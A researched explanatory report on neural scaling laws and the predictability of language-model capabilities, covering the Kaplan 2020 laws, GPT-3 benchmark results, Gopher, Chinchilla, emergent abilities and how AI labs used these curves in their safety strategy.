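# Scaling laws, emergent abilities and the predictability of AI capabilities: the evidence behind AI lab strategy, 2020 to 2022

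## What was being predicted: compute, loss, test scores and dangerous abilities

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set in January 2020, and over the next two years the organisations building the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, used such formulas to decide what to build. A lab can often use them to estimate a model's error before training it. To forecast from that estimate when a model will first be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a defended computer network, the lab must make several more inferences. The evidence is much stronger for some of these inferences than for others.

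### Models, compute and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at each position they produced 50,257 probabilities adding up to one. To write text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

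The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output probabilities. They start more or less at random. During training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly nudges the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. The models in the 2020 scaling study ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, has 175 billion.

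Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each parameter requires about six operations per token of training text: two to produce the prediction and roughly four to work out the adjustment. Compute is therefore close to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) used the openly available Pythia family of models to study forecasting. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²² operations, or FLOPs. Researchers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹, so training the Pythia model took about 250 PF-days.

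Loss is the model's average error on text it was not trained on. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model has received everything before the last word. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and at 0.1 it would be 2.30. The average over three positions with those probabilities is 1.03 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position. Loss cannot reach zero, because people writing a sentence have real choices about the next word, and no amount of training removes them.

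### Benchmarks and few-shot prompting

Most people want language models to do arithmetic, answer questions and write code, rather than to supply next-token probabilities. Researchers call tests of these abilities downstream tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most used, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. HumanEval consists of short Python programming problems, and the score is the share for which the model writes a working solution.

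Training a model to predict the next token does not obviously prepare it for other tasks, so before 2020 the usual practice was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples of each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, relied instead on few-shot prompting, in which the model's input contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. For translation, the input would be a series of English phrases, each with its French version, and then one more English phrase. The model's parameters do not change. This matters for forecasting because anyone can test the same trained model on a new task by typing a new input, even if nobody had thought of that task when the model was being trained.

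### The chain of links

Predicting a dangerous ability from a training budget takes four steps: from compute to loss, from loss to average performance across many tasks, from that average to performance on a particular task, and from that task to a capability that could do serious harm. A prediction can be right at one step and wrong at another.

The link from compute to loss has the best support. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code by fitting a curve to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results, and it proved accurate. But the curve is an observed regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model,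 since its slope can differ between experimental regimes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy loss follows such a curve at all. A lab that extrapolates the curve therefore takes the risk that it bends just beyond the data.

The connection between loss and average performance is looser. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) states that falling loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, on average. The GPT-3 results fit this pattern, since accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. Brown and colleagues, who reported those results, warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The average depends on which tests are included, and once models score close to full marks on most of them, loss can keep falling while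 the average hardly moves.

An average score can also rise steadily when the scores on individual tasks do not. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and models score zero on each one up to some size and full marks beyond it. If the hundred thresholds are spread evenly over the range of sizes, the average rises in a straight line, one point at a time, and can't be used to predict which task models will master next. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. Single abilities are even harder to detect from the loss. If one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to an addition problem, a model that goes from giving those answers a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.9 has almost learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.000045 nats.

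The last link, from performance on a task to danger, depends partly on what the test leaves out. An attacker must find a weakness in a computer system's software and then build an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of that weakness. A test of one skill is poor evidence about the other. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says benchmark results give policymakers only limited information about real-world risk. It adds that researchers sometimes discover, long after training a model, simple techniques that sharply improve its performance on certain tasks. Bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, further training, tools or more running time, is called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to elicit it.

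Forecasters can try to fit a benchmark score directly against compute, without predicting loss first, as OpenAI did with part of HumanEval. But predicting loss accurately does not show that test scores or dangerous abilities can be predicted too. Schaeffer and colleagues said they wanted forecasts of particular abilities partly because loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to society.

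### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call AI progress predictable may mean that the curve has no jumps, that they can forecast where it will go, or that someone knows which ability to look for. Much of the disagreement since 2022 comes from people switching between these meanings.

A score can rise smoothly and still be hard to forecast. If it goes from 2% to 4% to 8% over three models, the next model could get 16% or 9%, and either result would look smooth on a plot. A sudden change can be easy to forecast if its threshold is known. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, used melting ice as his simplest example of a change in kind that happens at a threshold. Ice melts abruptly, but because its melting point is known, anyone with a thermometer can tell when it is about to melt. The sharp rises in language models' scores were troubling because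 nobody knew the thresholds at which they would happen.

Whether a curve appears to jump also depends on how closely spaced the measurements are. The GPT-3 family had eight sizes, and the two largest were 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any ability that developed gradually between those two sizes would look like a jump on a chart. This is a good reason to doubt some reported jumps, but it offers developers limited reassurance. If a company's next model is thirteen times larger than its last, the company would still see a steep, continuous rise as a single step.

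Scaling curves don't show which abilities to look for, because to forecast a test score you need to have chosen the test. Ganguli and colleagues argued that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that draws on them, and that this problem gets worse as models grow.

Anthropic recently reported a sudden jump in an ability that was already being tracked. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that its report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The UK government's AI Security Institute had tracked this ability in successive models since 2023 and already considered progress rapid. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless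 called the model's skill at building exploits a "step-change", and gave it as one of the main reasons for withholding a general release.

The research group Epoch AI then combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. So people knew which ability to watch and that it was improving, but extrapolating the trend would still have been wrong by roughly half a year. Epoch AI could not say how large the advance was in finding weaknesses, as opposed to exploiting them, partly because no suitable benchmark left room for higher scores.

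### The continuity premise

If abilities arrive gradually, a lab can use each model to prepare for the next, finding and correcting faults while the system is still too weak to do much damage. But if a dangerous ability arrives suddenly, the first model to have it may be in public use before anyone has tested for it. Steinhardt worried in 2021 that an ability such as hacking could appear this way. He estimated that new capabilities took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology.

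An older, related argument about "fast" and "slow" AI takeoff was over whether AI of roughly human generality would come as a breakthrough in a small group or through continuous acceleration. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought continuous acceleration was more likely. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that continuous progress can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but steep.

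Labs that plan to learn from each model in turn assume that each new model will differ from the last by a step small enough to learn from. This assumption can be called the continuity premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states it most fully. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. This assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow over time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, capabilities could advance a great deal in a few months and the premise would still be true, because research effort would have grown as well. The premise lets the researchers focus on safety methods for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale,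 and leave far more powerful systems for later.

Shah and colleagues' premise allows for sudden improvements if they are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, are confined to narrow skills, and do not take a model from complete incapacity to reliable performance in a single step. The less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margin has to be, and at some point that protection becomes unaffordable.

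They draw on the history of technology, where large jumps are rare in fields that many people are working hard to improve, and on broad collections of benchmarks, where scores tend to rise without sudden leaps. They found only a few single tasks on which scores rose from chance to above 90% between one model and the next. GPT-3 made this jump on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made it on a task whose designers had picked it because larger models did worse on it. Both cases involved roughly a tenfold or greater increase in compute. They judge the evidence for the premise "relatively robust", but concede that an untested ability could spread overnight if outsiders found a new elicitation technique and it was applied to a model already in wide use.

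That judgement seems fair for general capability, the average in the middle of the chain. It applies to dangerous abilities only if a model with one outstanding skill will be held back by the skills it lacks. This is plausible for a system acting alone, but less so where a person supplies the missing skills. The 90% threshold is also too high where failed attempts have little consequence, because a model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

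## How training compute predicts loss, and what GPT-3 added

Well before 2020, researchers had found that a neural network's error changes in a regular way with the size of the network or the amount of training data. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues combined size, data and compute in one set of formulas for language models. They fitted the formulas over a wide enough range that a lab could use them to plan a model far larger than any in the experiments.

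### The experiments

The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. It contained about 23 billion tokens, of which the researchers kept 660 million for testing. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each based on about half a million tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection.

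Nearly all the models were transformers, the type of network that most large language models use. The researchers varied the number of parameters (from 768 to 1.5 billion), the amount of text (from 22 million to 23 billion tokens), the number and width of the layers, the batch size, and the length of the passages. They excluded the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from the parameter count. Without it, models with different numbers of layers fell on one curve instead of separate ones.

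A transformer's shape had very little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. A lab could therefore estimate a large model's loss before settling the details of its design. The kind of network did matter, because LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

The researchers trained their models on web pages popular on Reddit, but also tested them on books, Wikipedia and other text. Loss was higher on this other text by a roughly constant amount and fell at about the same rate as the models grew, so the trend also held for text unlike the training data.

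### The three power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one power law for each resource, on the assumption that the other resources were not holding the model back:

| What limits the model | Loss in nats | Effect of ten times as much |
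|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, in PF-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The fits covered six orders of magnitude in parameters, a little over two in data, and eight in compute. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point could end with losses about 0.02 nats apart, which is small compared with the effect of doubling a model's size.

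The C in the last row is the compute each run would have needed with small, efficient batches. The researchers calculated this figure instead of using the actual compute because they had trained with one batch size throughout, which is wasteful for some models. The law also assumes the best model size for each budget.

For a budget of 1 PF-day, the formula gives a loss of 3.1 × 10⁸ raised to the power 0.050, or about 2.66 nats. The loss falls to 2.37 at 10 PF-days, 2.11 at 100 and 1.88 at 1,000. GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, for which the formula gives 1.76. A model with a loss of 2.66 gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 7%, and one with a loss of 1.76 gives it 17%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

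Small differences in the exponent substantially change the predicted loss when extrapolating this far. Kaplan and colleagues also published a fit to the compute they had actually used, with an exponent of 0.057 and a constant of 1.6 × 10⁷. At 1 PF-day, the two formulas differ by less than 0.1 nats. At GPT-3's training compute, this second formula predicts a loss of 1.61 nats, 0.15 lower than the adjusted one. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the adjusted formula for prediction.

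The large constants depend on the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so they have no deeper meaning. The figure of 3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1 nat per token. If a different tokenizer cut the text into longer tokens and the loss per token were 10% higher, the constant would have to rise by a factor of 1.1 to the power 20, or nearly seven, to describe the same models. Some kinds of text are also easier to predict than others. For both reasons, applying the 2020 numbers to another lab's model is guesswork.

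### Dividing a budget between size and data

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues described the loss of a partly trained model as the sum of two terms. The first depends on model size and has an exponent of 0.077, and the second depends on the number of updates and has an exponent of 0.76. Doubling the model's size cuts the first term by 5%, while doubling the number of updates cuts the second by 41%. The second term soon becomes small, and after that extra compute lowers loss more if it is used for a bigger model.

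"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that training uses compute most efficiently if it stops when the loss is still about 10% above its final value. Researchers at the time usually trained until the model had almost stopped improving. Compared with training a model to within 2% of its final loss, stopping at 10% would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times as large and about an eighth as many updates.

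It followed that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a lab should build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers these results, notes that this seems to contradict the separate laws for data and parameters, in which loss falls faster with data. But the data law describes training on a limited amount of text until the model stops improving. The compute split applies to a lab with plenty of text and limited compute, and in the 2020 experiments larger models needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss.

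The rule could not hold indefinitely, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where it would fail. If the amount of text grows as slowly as the rule prescribes, at some budget the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 10⁴ PF-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The crossing is very sensitive to rounding, and the constants as printed in the paper put it nearer 10⁵ PF-days. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that it might mark the point at which a model had extracted all the reliable information in its text, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Their largest standard run would have used about 14 PF-days.

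### GPT-3 as a test of the law

GPT-3 got most of the way there within four months. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest used 3,640 PF-days of compute. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the January study, predicted that a giant model would keep improving and used the scaling laws to guide its size and data.

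Brown and colleagues added six tiny models to the loss comparison, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure". The training text had also changed, with about 60% now coming from Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, which OpenAI had filtered for quality.

This is good evidence, since the researchers had published the law before they reported the result. But the two teams overlapped and used the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture, so it was not an independent replication. The second-largest model used 268 PF-days, so the evidence for the last order of magnitude of compute comes from a single training run.

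Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the pattern held beyond language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, they found that loss also fell smoothly with compute for images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. The best model size grew with compute at a similar rate in each case. Their formula was a power law plus a constant for the part of the loss that no model could remove. The January formulas had no such constant, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight lines would eventually have to level off.

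### What lower loss bought

OpenAI built GPT-3 to find out whether a model with lower loss would also be better at tasks that people cared about. Brown and colleagues published scores for all eight models on dozens of benchmarks. The table gives few-shot results, in per cent, for four of these. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer without looking anything up. PIQA tests common sense about the physical world, and in RTE the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score about 50% on either. SuperGLUE is an average over eight language tests, including RTE.

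| Parameters | Compute (PF-days) | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE average | PIQA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 7.0 | 50.2 | 64.3 | 52.3 |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 16.3 | 56.2 | 69.4 | 48.4 |
| 760 million | 15.8 | 26.5 | 56.8 | 72.0 | 46.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 32.1 | 60.0 | 74.3 | 50.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 55.2 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 56.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 51.6 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 49.5 |
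| 13 billion | 268 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 60.6 |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 82.3 | 72.9 |

TriviaQA is the strongest evidence of smooth progress. Each model scored higher than the next smaller one, and Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models absorb more facts. The SuperGLUE average also rose, with one small dip, as did the average across 42 benchmarks.

PIQA accuracy rose at every step, but slowly, gaining 18 points over a 1,400-fold increase in compute. Some of the final score may also come from test items that appeared in the training text. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. About 29% of the PIQA items overlapped with the training text, and the largest model scored 79.3% on the rest.

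On RTE the first six models scored around 50%. The version used here has only 277 items, so a model that guessed would often score three points above or below that figure. The 13-billion-parameter model did somewhat better, and the largest scored 72.9%. The first six results gave no reason to expect this, yet RTE contributed to a SuperGLUE average whose rise looks fairly steady. ANLI, a harder test of the same kind with three possible answers, showed a similar pattern. All the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance, and GPT-3 reached 40% on the last of its three rounds.

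On other tasks, performance barely improved with scale or improved abruptly. GPT-3 still scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and could almost never correct a word spelled backwards, but it was far better at arithmetic than every smaller model. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that a smooth decline in loss might hide such changes.

Prompting also affected how smoothly scores rose with model size. When Brown and colleagues gave the models TriviaQA questions without worked examples, the score rose by only 3 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, from 38.7% to 41.8%, and then by more than 22 points, to 64.3%, at 175 billion. With examples, the same two steps were 6 and 14 points. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format with examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised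 GPT-3's by 10%, so results from the smallest model alone would not have predicted the format's effect on GPT-3.

### Gopher and the shortage of data

After GPT-3, other labs also made their models larger while training them on about the same amount of text. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million, on 300 billion tokens each (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*).

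There were good reasons to expect Gopher's loss to be higher than a straight line drawn through its smaller relatives would predict. One reason comes from the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which gave a formula for loss based on both model size and amount of data. For Gopher's parameters and tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.63 nats, about 8% higher than the 1.51 it gives for unlimited text. For the 44-million-parameter model, the difference is negligible. The formula's constants come from another dataset and tokenizer, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that loss should rise above the line for the largest models in a family trained this way.

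To save memory, DeepMind also stored the parameters of its two largest models in a less precise number format than the others, and later found that this had somewhat reduced their performance. Any shortfall in Gopher's loss could therefore come from the text, the number format or a real weakening of the effect of scale, and the published runs can't fully separate these causes.

Gopher's test results were as uneven as GPT-3's. Across 152 tasks, Rae and colleagues found the largest gains from scale in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and smaller gains in logic and mathematics.

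### Chinchilla's correction

A few months later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that labs had been dividing their compute budgets badly between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division.

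They began by training models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each. Plotted against size, the loss at each budget formed a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had seen too little text on the other. Finally they fitted a single formula to the results of both sets of runs:

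L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Since compute C is about 6 × N × D, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one of these two terms only by raising the other. Loss is lowest when raising N by a small percentage and lowering D to match, or the reverse, no longer reduces it, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

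That is nearly what Hoffmann and colleagues found. Their three estimates of the exponent for size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, raising the exponent from 0.46 to 0.50 makes the recommended model about a third larger, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.73 makes the model nearly five times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Labs usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. In the 2020 experiments, all models followed a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. A model measured partway through still had a high learning rate, so its loss was worse than if its schedule had been planned for a shorter run, and short runs looked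 less useful than they were. The effect was strongest at small budgets, where it made small models trained for longer look better, and it faded as budgets grew. The best size therefore seemed to rise with compute faster than it really did. The 2020 models were also generally much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the relationship curves slightly as models grow.

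The researchers tested their result by training a new model with as much compute as Gopher had used, about 6,700 PF-days. They had estimated, using three methods, that the best size for that compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text.

Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the difference was about 0.08 nats, or 4%. Under the 2020 compute law, a gain of that size would take slightly more than twice the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues advised some caution about these results and put more weight on other tests, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and its training data was therefore more likely to include some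 of the test text. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against Gopher's 60.0%, and was better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four. Its score was also above the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had, on average, expected the best model to reach by June 2023, more than a year later. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, Chinchilla scored 65.1%, against Gopher's 54.4%.

Two models trained with the same compute thus differed substantially in both loss and test scores. The 2020 compute law was meant to give the lowest loss achievable with a given compute budget, but it did not, because it assumed a poor split of that budget between model size and training data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a little over a trillion tokens.

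Hoffmann and colleagues' own numbers have needed correction too. Their third method gave an exponent of 0.46 with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455, which is very narrow for a fit to a few hundred runs and doesn't overlap with the interval from the second method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly rebuilt the data behind the fit and disputed these intervals. Hoffmann's team had acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare, Gopher and Chinchilla, and that the curvature in their data meant they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

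### What survived

The general shape of the curve has held up much better than the specific numbers. In all of these studies, loss fell smoothly, with diminishing returns, as labs added compute and used it sensibly. The exponents for dividing a compute budget between model size and data did not hold up, and the large constants were never meant to apply beyond one dataset and tokenizer.

The formula's constant term, which sets the floor that loss approaches, also changed, and this matters for long forecasts. If the true floor is 1.5 nats, a model starts at 3.5, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the distance to the floor, the loss is 3.10 after one increase and 2.78 after two. A pure power law that falls by about 11% each time gives 3.12 and 2.78, which is too close to tell apart on those data. After six increases, the first formula gives 2.02 and the second 1.75. A good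 fit over the range a lab has measured is therefore weak evidence about which formula is right further out.

A lab does not need universal constants, because it can fit a curve to small models trained on its own data, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Labs today can probably predict loss accurately over several orders of magnitude if they keep their data and methods fixed, but much less accurately when applying one lab's curve to another lab's models. *Agentic Large Language Models* is consistent with this, since it describes scaling laws as functions fitted to test data, with results that differ between studies.

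The survey adds that Chinchilla's ratio, about 20 tokens for each parameter, is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model has reason to train a smaller one for longer and accept a somewhat higher loss, because each answer then costs less to produce. The company can still estimate that loss in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, but this is harder for an outsider who knows only how much compute the company used.

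## How AI labs and their critics read the smooth curves, 2020 to 2021

Kaplan and colleagues ended their January 2020 paper by comparing their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and holds for almost any gas, whatever its molecules are like. A language model's loss likewise depended on size, data and compute, and very little on the details of its design. They hoped someone would find a theory to explain the laws, as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of molecules. They had no such theory, and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious".

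Kaplan and colleagues warned that the smooth change in their curves could hide major changes in kind. They summed this up as "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their example was economic growth. An economy's total output grows fairly steadily, but the total doesn't show which inventions were behind it. The ideal gas law has a similar limit, though Kaplan and colleagues didn't take their comparison with it that far. Nitrogen and steam both follow the law closely when they are hot enough, but it can't predict that at normal pressure nitrogen turns liquid at −196°C and steam at 100°C.

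They also explained why a small drop in loss might matter a great deal. If random tokens were added to every passage in the test set, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount. Any improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total, although the models would be no worse. Kaplan and colleagues therefore thought it would be better to measure how far a model's loss is above the unavoidable part. If that part is 1.5 nats, a model that goes from 1.7 to 1.6 has cut its loss by only 6% but has halved the distance. In 2020 nobody knew the unavoidable loss for ordinary text, so nobody could tell how much a given improvement mattered.

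In the same discussion, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the results "strongly suggest" that larger models will keep performing better. They added that big models may matter more than big data, a judgement that Chinchilla later undercut, and called for more work on splitting a single model across many chips. Readers could find reasons in the discussion both to build much larger models and to expect surprises from them.

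### The October 2020 workshop

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and several other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Their fields included computer science, philosophy and political science, and the meeting's rules barred attributing remarks to named people. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. One participant said the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics" because it was so stable and predictable. Several others expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3, and expected those models to learn new skills more readily from a few examples.

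The participant's remark was about capabilities, so it goes further than Kaplan and colleagues' gas-law comparison, which was about loss. The public evidence on capabilities was mostly GPT-3's test scores. The remark fits the steady gains on TriviaQA but not the late jumps on RTE and arithmetic.

Others at the workshop were less sure what they were dealing with, and several people there trusted the scaling trend without knowing what it would produce. One participant said GPT-3's large "capability surface" made it hard to list all its uses or ensure they were safe. GPT-3 accepts any text as input, so nobody could anticipate everything it might do. Another called the model "completely alien". Tamkin and colleagues drew research questions from the day, including why language models improve so much with scale and whether scale alone would bring causal reasoning and common sense.

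### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist outside the labs, offered a bolder reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions of it. In Gwern's view, more sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it eventually becomes the easiest way to do well on a large and varied body of data.

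Gwern linked prediction error to intelligence by describing what a model has to learn to reach each level of loss, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs gets to about 5, and one that has learned which words exist gets to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rare and each one hardly affects the average. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random has a loss less than 0.02 bits higher than one that always gets the pronoun right. Describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

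Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits below what the models had reached. He argued that this gap contains everything the models still get wrong, including cause and effect, common sense and other people's motives. A model that closed the gap would predict text as well as a person does, and it would be hard to claim that such a model understood nothing.

This argument is about the end point, and Gwern admitted that he had never found it convincing by itself, because the training might require more text than exists or a computer far beyond anything people could build. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had learned to pick up tasks from examples and had cost roughly $5 million to train. He had expected the curves to begin bending by about 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't.

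Gwern then calculated that if the loss curve held for another thousandfold increase in compute, loss would fall from about 1.73 to about 1.24, a drop of nearly 30%. He compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he said had halved the loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the figure of 3.3 is in bits per token, and the other two are in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats per token, so GPT-3 cut it by only about a quarter. (The models were also tested on different texts, so even this is approximate.) Gwern's figures therefore made the drop from the thousandfold increase look much smaller than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when it would be slightly larger in proportional terms.

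The correction makes the extrapolation more striking, but it doesn't help answer Gwern's next question, which was what abilities the lower loss would bring. He said he didn't know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. He also didn't know of anyone who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. His account of the last fractions of a bit makes such forecasts look even harder, since the most valuable abilities would barely change the average loss.

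### Extrapolating GPT-3's test scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the published results of the eight GPT-3 models to predict the benchmark scores of larger ones. He first fitted the scores on each group of benchmarks to the models' loss, then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each further drop in loss would take.

He did not plot scores directly against model size, because a line through those points would have understated how much better a larger, efficiently trained model would do. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones and made them unusually good for their size.

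Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into the 11 categories of the GPT-3 paper and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Scores in most categories rose in roughly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss, and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling the letters of words, and the inference test ANLI. He left these three out of his straight-line extrapolations, and also tried S-shaped curves for every category except ANLI. He warned that with noisy data it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend, and he had almost no such points.

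Finnveden also found that the number of arithmetic tests OpenAI ran affected how smooth its overall progress looked. OpenAI's plot of average performance turned upwards at the largest model. Ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic, compared with about four and a half in a typical category, so the sudden rise in arithmetic scores had a large effect on the average. When he gave every category equal weight, much of the upturn disappeared.

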